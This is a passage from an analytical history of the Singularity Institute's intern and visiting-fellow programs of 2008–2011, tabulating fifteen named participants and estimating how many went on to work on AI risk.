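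Paul Christiano was in none of the programs between 2008 and 2011, so counting him as an alumnus would overstate what the fellowships achieved. He attended the Institute's one-week mathematics workshop in November 2012. The workshop produced a result, which Muehlhauser called "probabilistic metamathematics", about how a formal system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. According to Muehlhauser, Christiano was still developing the result a year later and had just given a talk about it at Harvard. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe.

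### Donors and people who kept other work

When Mike Blume left the house's computers to Helm, he hoped to earn enough as a programmer to pay for two or three interns. By December 2012 he was one of the eight donors behind the Institute's $115,000 matching fund. An equal share would be

$115,000 ÷ 8 = $14,375,

enough for a little over 14 months of one fellow's food, lodging and travel at the 2009 rate of $1,000 a month. Two or three interns would have cost $24,000 to $36,000 a year. The donors may have given very unequal amounts, so Blume could have done much better or worse than this. He had at any rate kept his plan for more than two years, and could afford to be a major donor.

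By then the money no longer paid for interns in a shared house, and the Institute planned to spend much more of what it raised on research. Blume had meant to replace his own labor with other volunteers' labor, but he ended up helping fund a program that hired specialists.

The Swedish developer and komponisto had also planned to give away part of their earnings, but we don't know whether either did.

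Thomas Colthurst showed no sign of wanting a new career after his month in Santa Clara. On his website, thomaswc, he called it his "summer non-vacation" and answered friends' questions about what he had done. Asked whether it was too early to worry about an intelligence explosion, he said it might be for a given individual, but almost certainly was not for society as a whole. He explained the Institute's position by analogy with nuclear weapons, saying it would have been good if people had thought hard about their dangers decades or even centuries before anyone built them.

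Colthurst's position was consistent with going back to his old work. A society can decide that a few hundred people should study a distant danger without obliging any particular person to join them. Colthurst still held this view after hearing the Institute's case firsthand for a month. Salamon would have answered that almost nobody was doing this work in 2010, so one more person mattered a great deal.

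### How many stayed in AI risk work

A participant counts as having "stayed" if, in any calendar year after the year of their first visit, they did paid work for an organization concerned with AI risk or published research on it. Giving money does not count, nor does building AI for a company, unless the job is about AI's risks. In February 2011 the Institute told Karnofsky that Google's artificial general intelligence team had hired "a friend of the community", citing this as a sign of outside recognition. Such a job might let someone make AI safer from inside the company, but it might also make the danger arrive sooner.

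The denominator is the fifteen people known by full name who were, or probably were, interns or visiting fellows. It excludes staff who were there to run things and research associates, whom the Institute chose because they already worked on its problems. It also excludes Boot Camp participants, who wrote about the camp without giving their names. Fifteen people also came in the summer of 2009, but the two groups only partly overlap.

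| Name | Program | Dates | Later work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Summer intern, probably | 2009 | Institute researcher from 2011 | Muehlhauser; Singularity Institute |
| Peter de Blanc | Visiting fellow | 2009 | Institute research fellow by February 2011 | Open Philanthropy |
| Louie Helm | Visiting fellow, probably | 2010 | Institute director of development from 2011; still there in 2013 | Muehlhauser; Open Philanthropy |
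| Kaj Sotala | Visiting fellow | From April 2010 | Institute staff from September 2012 | Singularity Institute |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Visiting fellow | From April 2011 | Institute executive director, then grantmaking | Muehlhauser; Open Philanthropy |
| Katja Grace | Visiting fellow | Unknown | AI Impacts; still in the field in 2026 | Kumar; Grace |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Visiting fellow | By 2012, probably 2011 | Academic research on AI safety | LessWrong comment; papers with Fox |
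| Mike Blume | Summer intern, then visiting fellow | 2009–2010 | Donor in 2012 | xuenay; Singularity Institute |
| Thomas Colthurst | Visiting fellow | One month in 2010 | Apparently his previous work | thomaswc |
| Rolf Nelson | Visiting fellow | By 2009 | Startup in 2010, then unknown | xuenay |
| Henrik Jonsson | Summer intern | 2009 | Unknown; probably programming | Papers of 2009; LessWrong comment |
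| Thomas McCabe | Visiting fellow | By 2009 | Unknown after a 2011 announcement about The Uncertain Future | The announcement |
| Nick Tarleton | Summer intern, probably | 2009 | Unknown after he was at the house in 2010 | LessWrong comments |
| Steven Kaas | Summer intern, probably | 2009 | Unknown | xuenay |
| Andrew Hay | Summer intern, probably | 2009 | Unknown | xuenay |

Under this rule, the first seven people in the table stayed in the field, Blume and Colthurst did not, and the outcomes of the other six are unknown. Of the nine people with known outcomes, seven (78%) stayed. If all six of the others left, the share falls to 7 of 15, or 47%. That lower figure would rise to 53% if Blume's donations counted as staying, or fall to 43% if Shulman, who was already committed, were left out.

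Even 43% is probably too high for the programs as a whole, because some of these people's visits are on record only because of what they did next. Muehlhauser's appears in an appeal to hire him, Grace's in a professional biography, and Yampolskiy's in a discussion of his papers. A fellow who spent two months at the house and then became an accountant would be much less likely to appear in such sources. Records from the time of the visits, such as papers, diaries and interviews, name the other twelve. Of those, only Shulman, de Blanc, Helm and Sotala are known to have stayed, which is 33%, or 27% without Shulman. This group is not a random sample either, because people who wrote papers were more likely than others to become researchers.

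The share of all visitors who stayed in the field could be lower still. The house held about ten people at a time, and the rolling fellowships ran for 16 months, from December 2009 to March 2011, which makes about 160 months of visits. If the average stay was two months (a guess), 80 people came, and the fifteen from the summer of 2009 bring the total to 95. Seven out of 95 is about 7%. If the average stay was four months, the total would be 55 and the share about 13%. Both figures assume that every unnamed visitor left the field, which is surely too pessimistic.

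The rule also requires little time in the field. De Blanc qualifies because he was on the staff about a year and a half after his first summer, while Grace, who also qualifies, was still working in the field in 2026. A stricter rule, such as ten years in the field, would leave Grace, probably Muehlhauser, and Yampolskiy if he kept publishing on AI safety. The programs supplied the Institute with staff for its next few years, but the count does not show that they produced many lifelong specialists.

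### Whose plans changed during a stay

Not everyone who stayed in the field entered it because of a visit. Salamon was already on the staff when she chose the 2009 interns, and she later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which took over the Institute's teaching. Shulman had been writing papers for the Institute as a volunteer, and de Blanc had proved the first version of his theorem by 2007. The programs gave these people company and a place to work, but they would probably have worked on similar questions anyway, as would Yampolskiy, who already had a research career.

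Of the participants, Blume changed direction most clearly. He arrived on a leave of absence from his physics doctorate and within a year had given up physics for good. He told xuenay that living in the group had "pushed me to take on responsibilities I hadn't before", and that he thought it had made him stronger. His examples were learning to drive and running the network.

Muehlhauser changed jobs, but he had been interested in the subject well before he came. He had already read the arguments about an intelligence explosion and was writing on LessWrong about how the Institute should publish. The visit changed his opinion of himself. He later told viewers of his video not to "fall prey to the sin of underconfidence", and repeated Salamon's advice to let the Institute be the one to say no. He is the best evidence, among participants whose careers are known, for her argument that timid applicants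 were worth the effort.

In both cases, talking to someone had made the difference. Blume had read Yudkowsky for a long time without planning to do anything about AI, and moved after one conversation with Salamon. Muehlhauser needed a call from Helm. If Helm joined the staff because of his time at the house, the program deserves some indirect credit for Muehlhauser too, though Helm might have volunteered anyway.

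It is harder to tell whether the visits influenced what Grace, Helm and Sotala did next. All three went on to work on AI risk, but none of them is known to have credited the visit for this in those years. Sotala did write about what he wanted to do after the program, and the Institute hired him about two years after his visit.

Other participants described a lasting effect on how they thought but did not mention their careers. Commenting on Salamon's December 2009 call, someone who had been in the 2008 intern program and visited the 2009 one several times wrote that the ideas they had discussed there "still inform my writing and thinking now". Another commenter, who had been there both summers, agreed wholeheartedly with Salamon that it felt like learning to think. These comments make it more likely that the Institute had its own interns in 2008, separate from the students Google paid to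 work on OpenCog.

A participant in the one-week mini-camp of 2011 attributed most of their later improvements directly to things they had learned at the camp. They had also stayed in California for the summer, where people around the Institute showed them how much more they could do and helped them stick to their plans. The Boot Camp participant, who had also become more successful, did not know whether the course had contributed.
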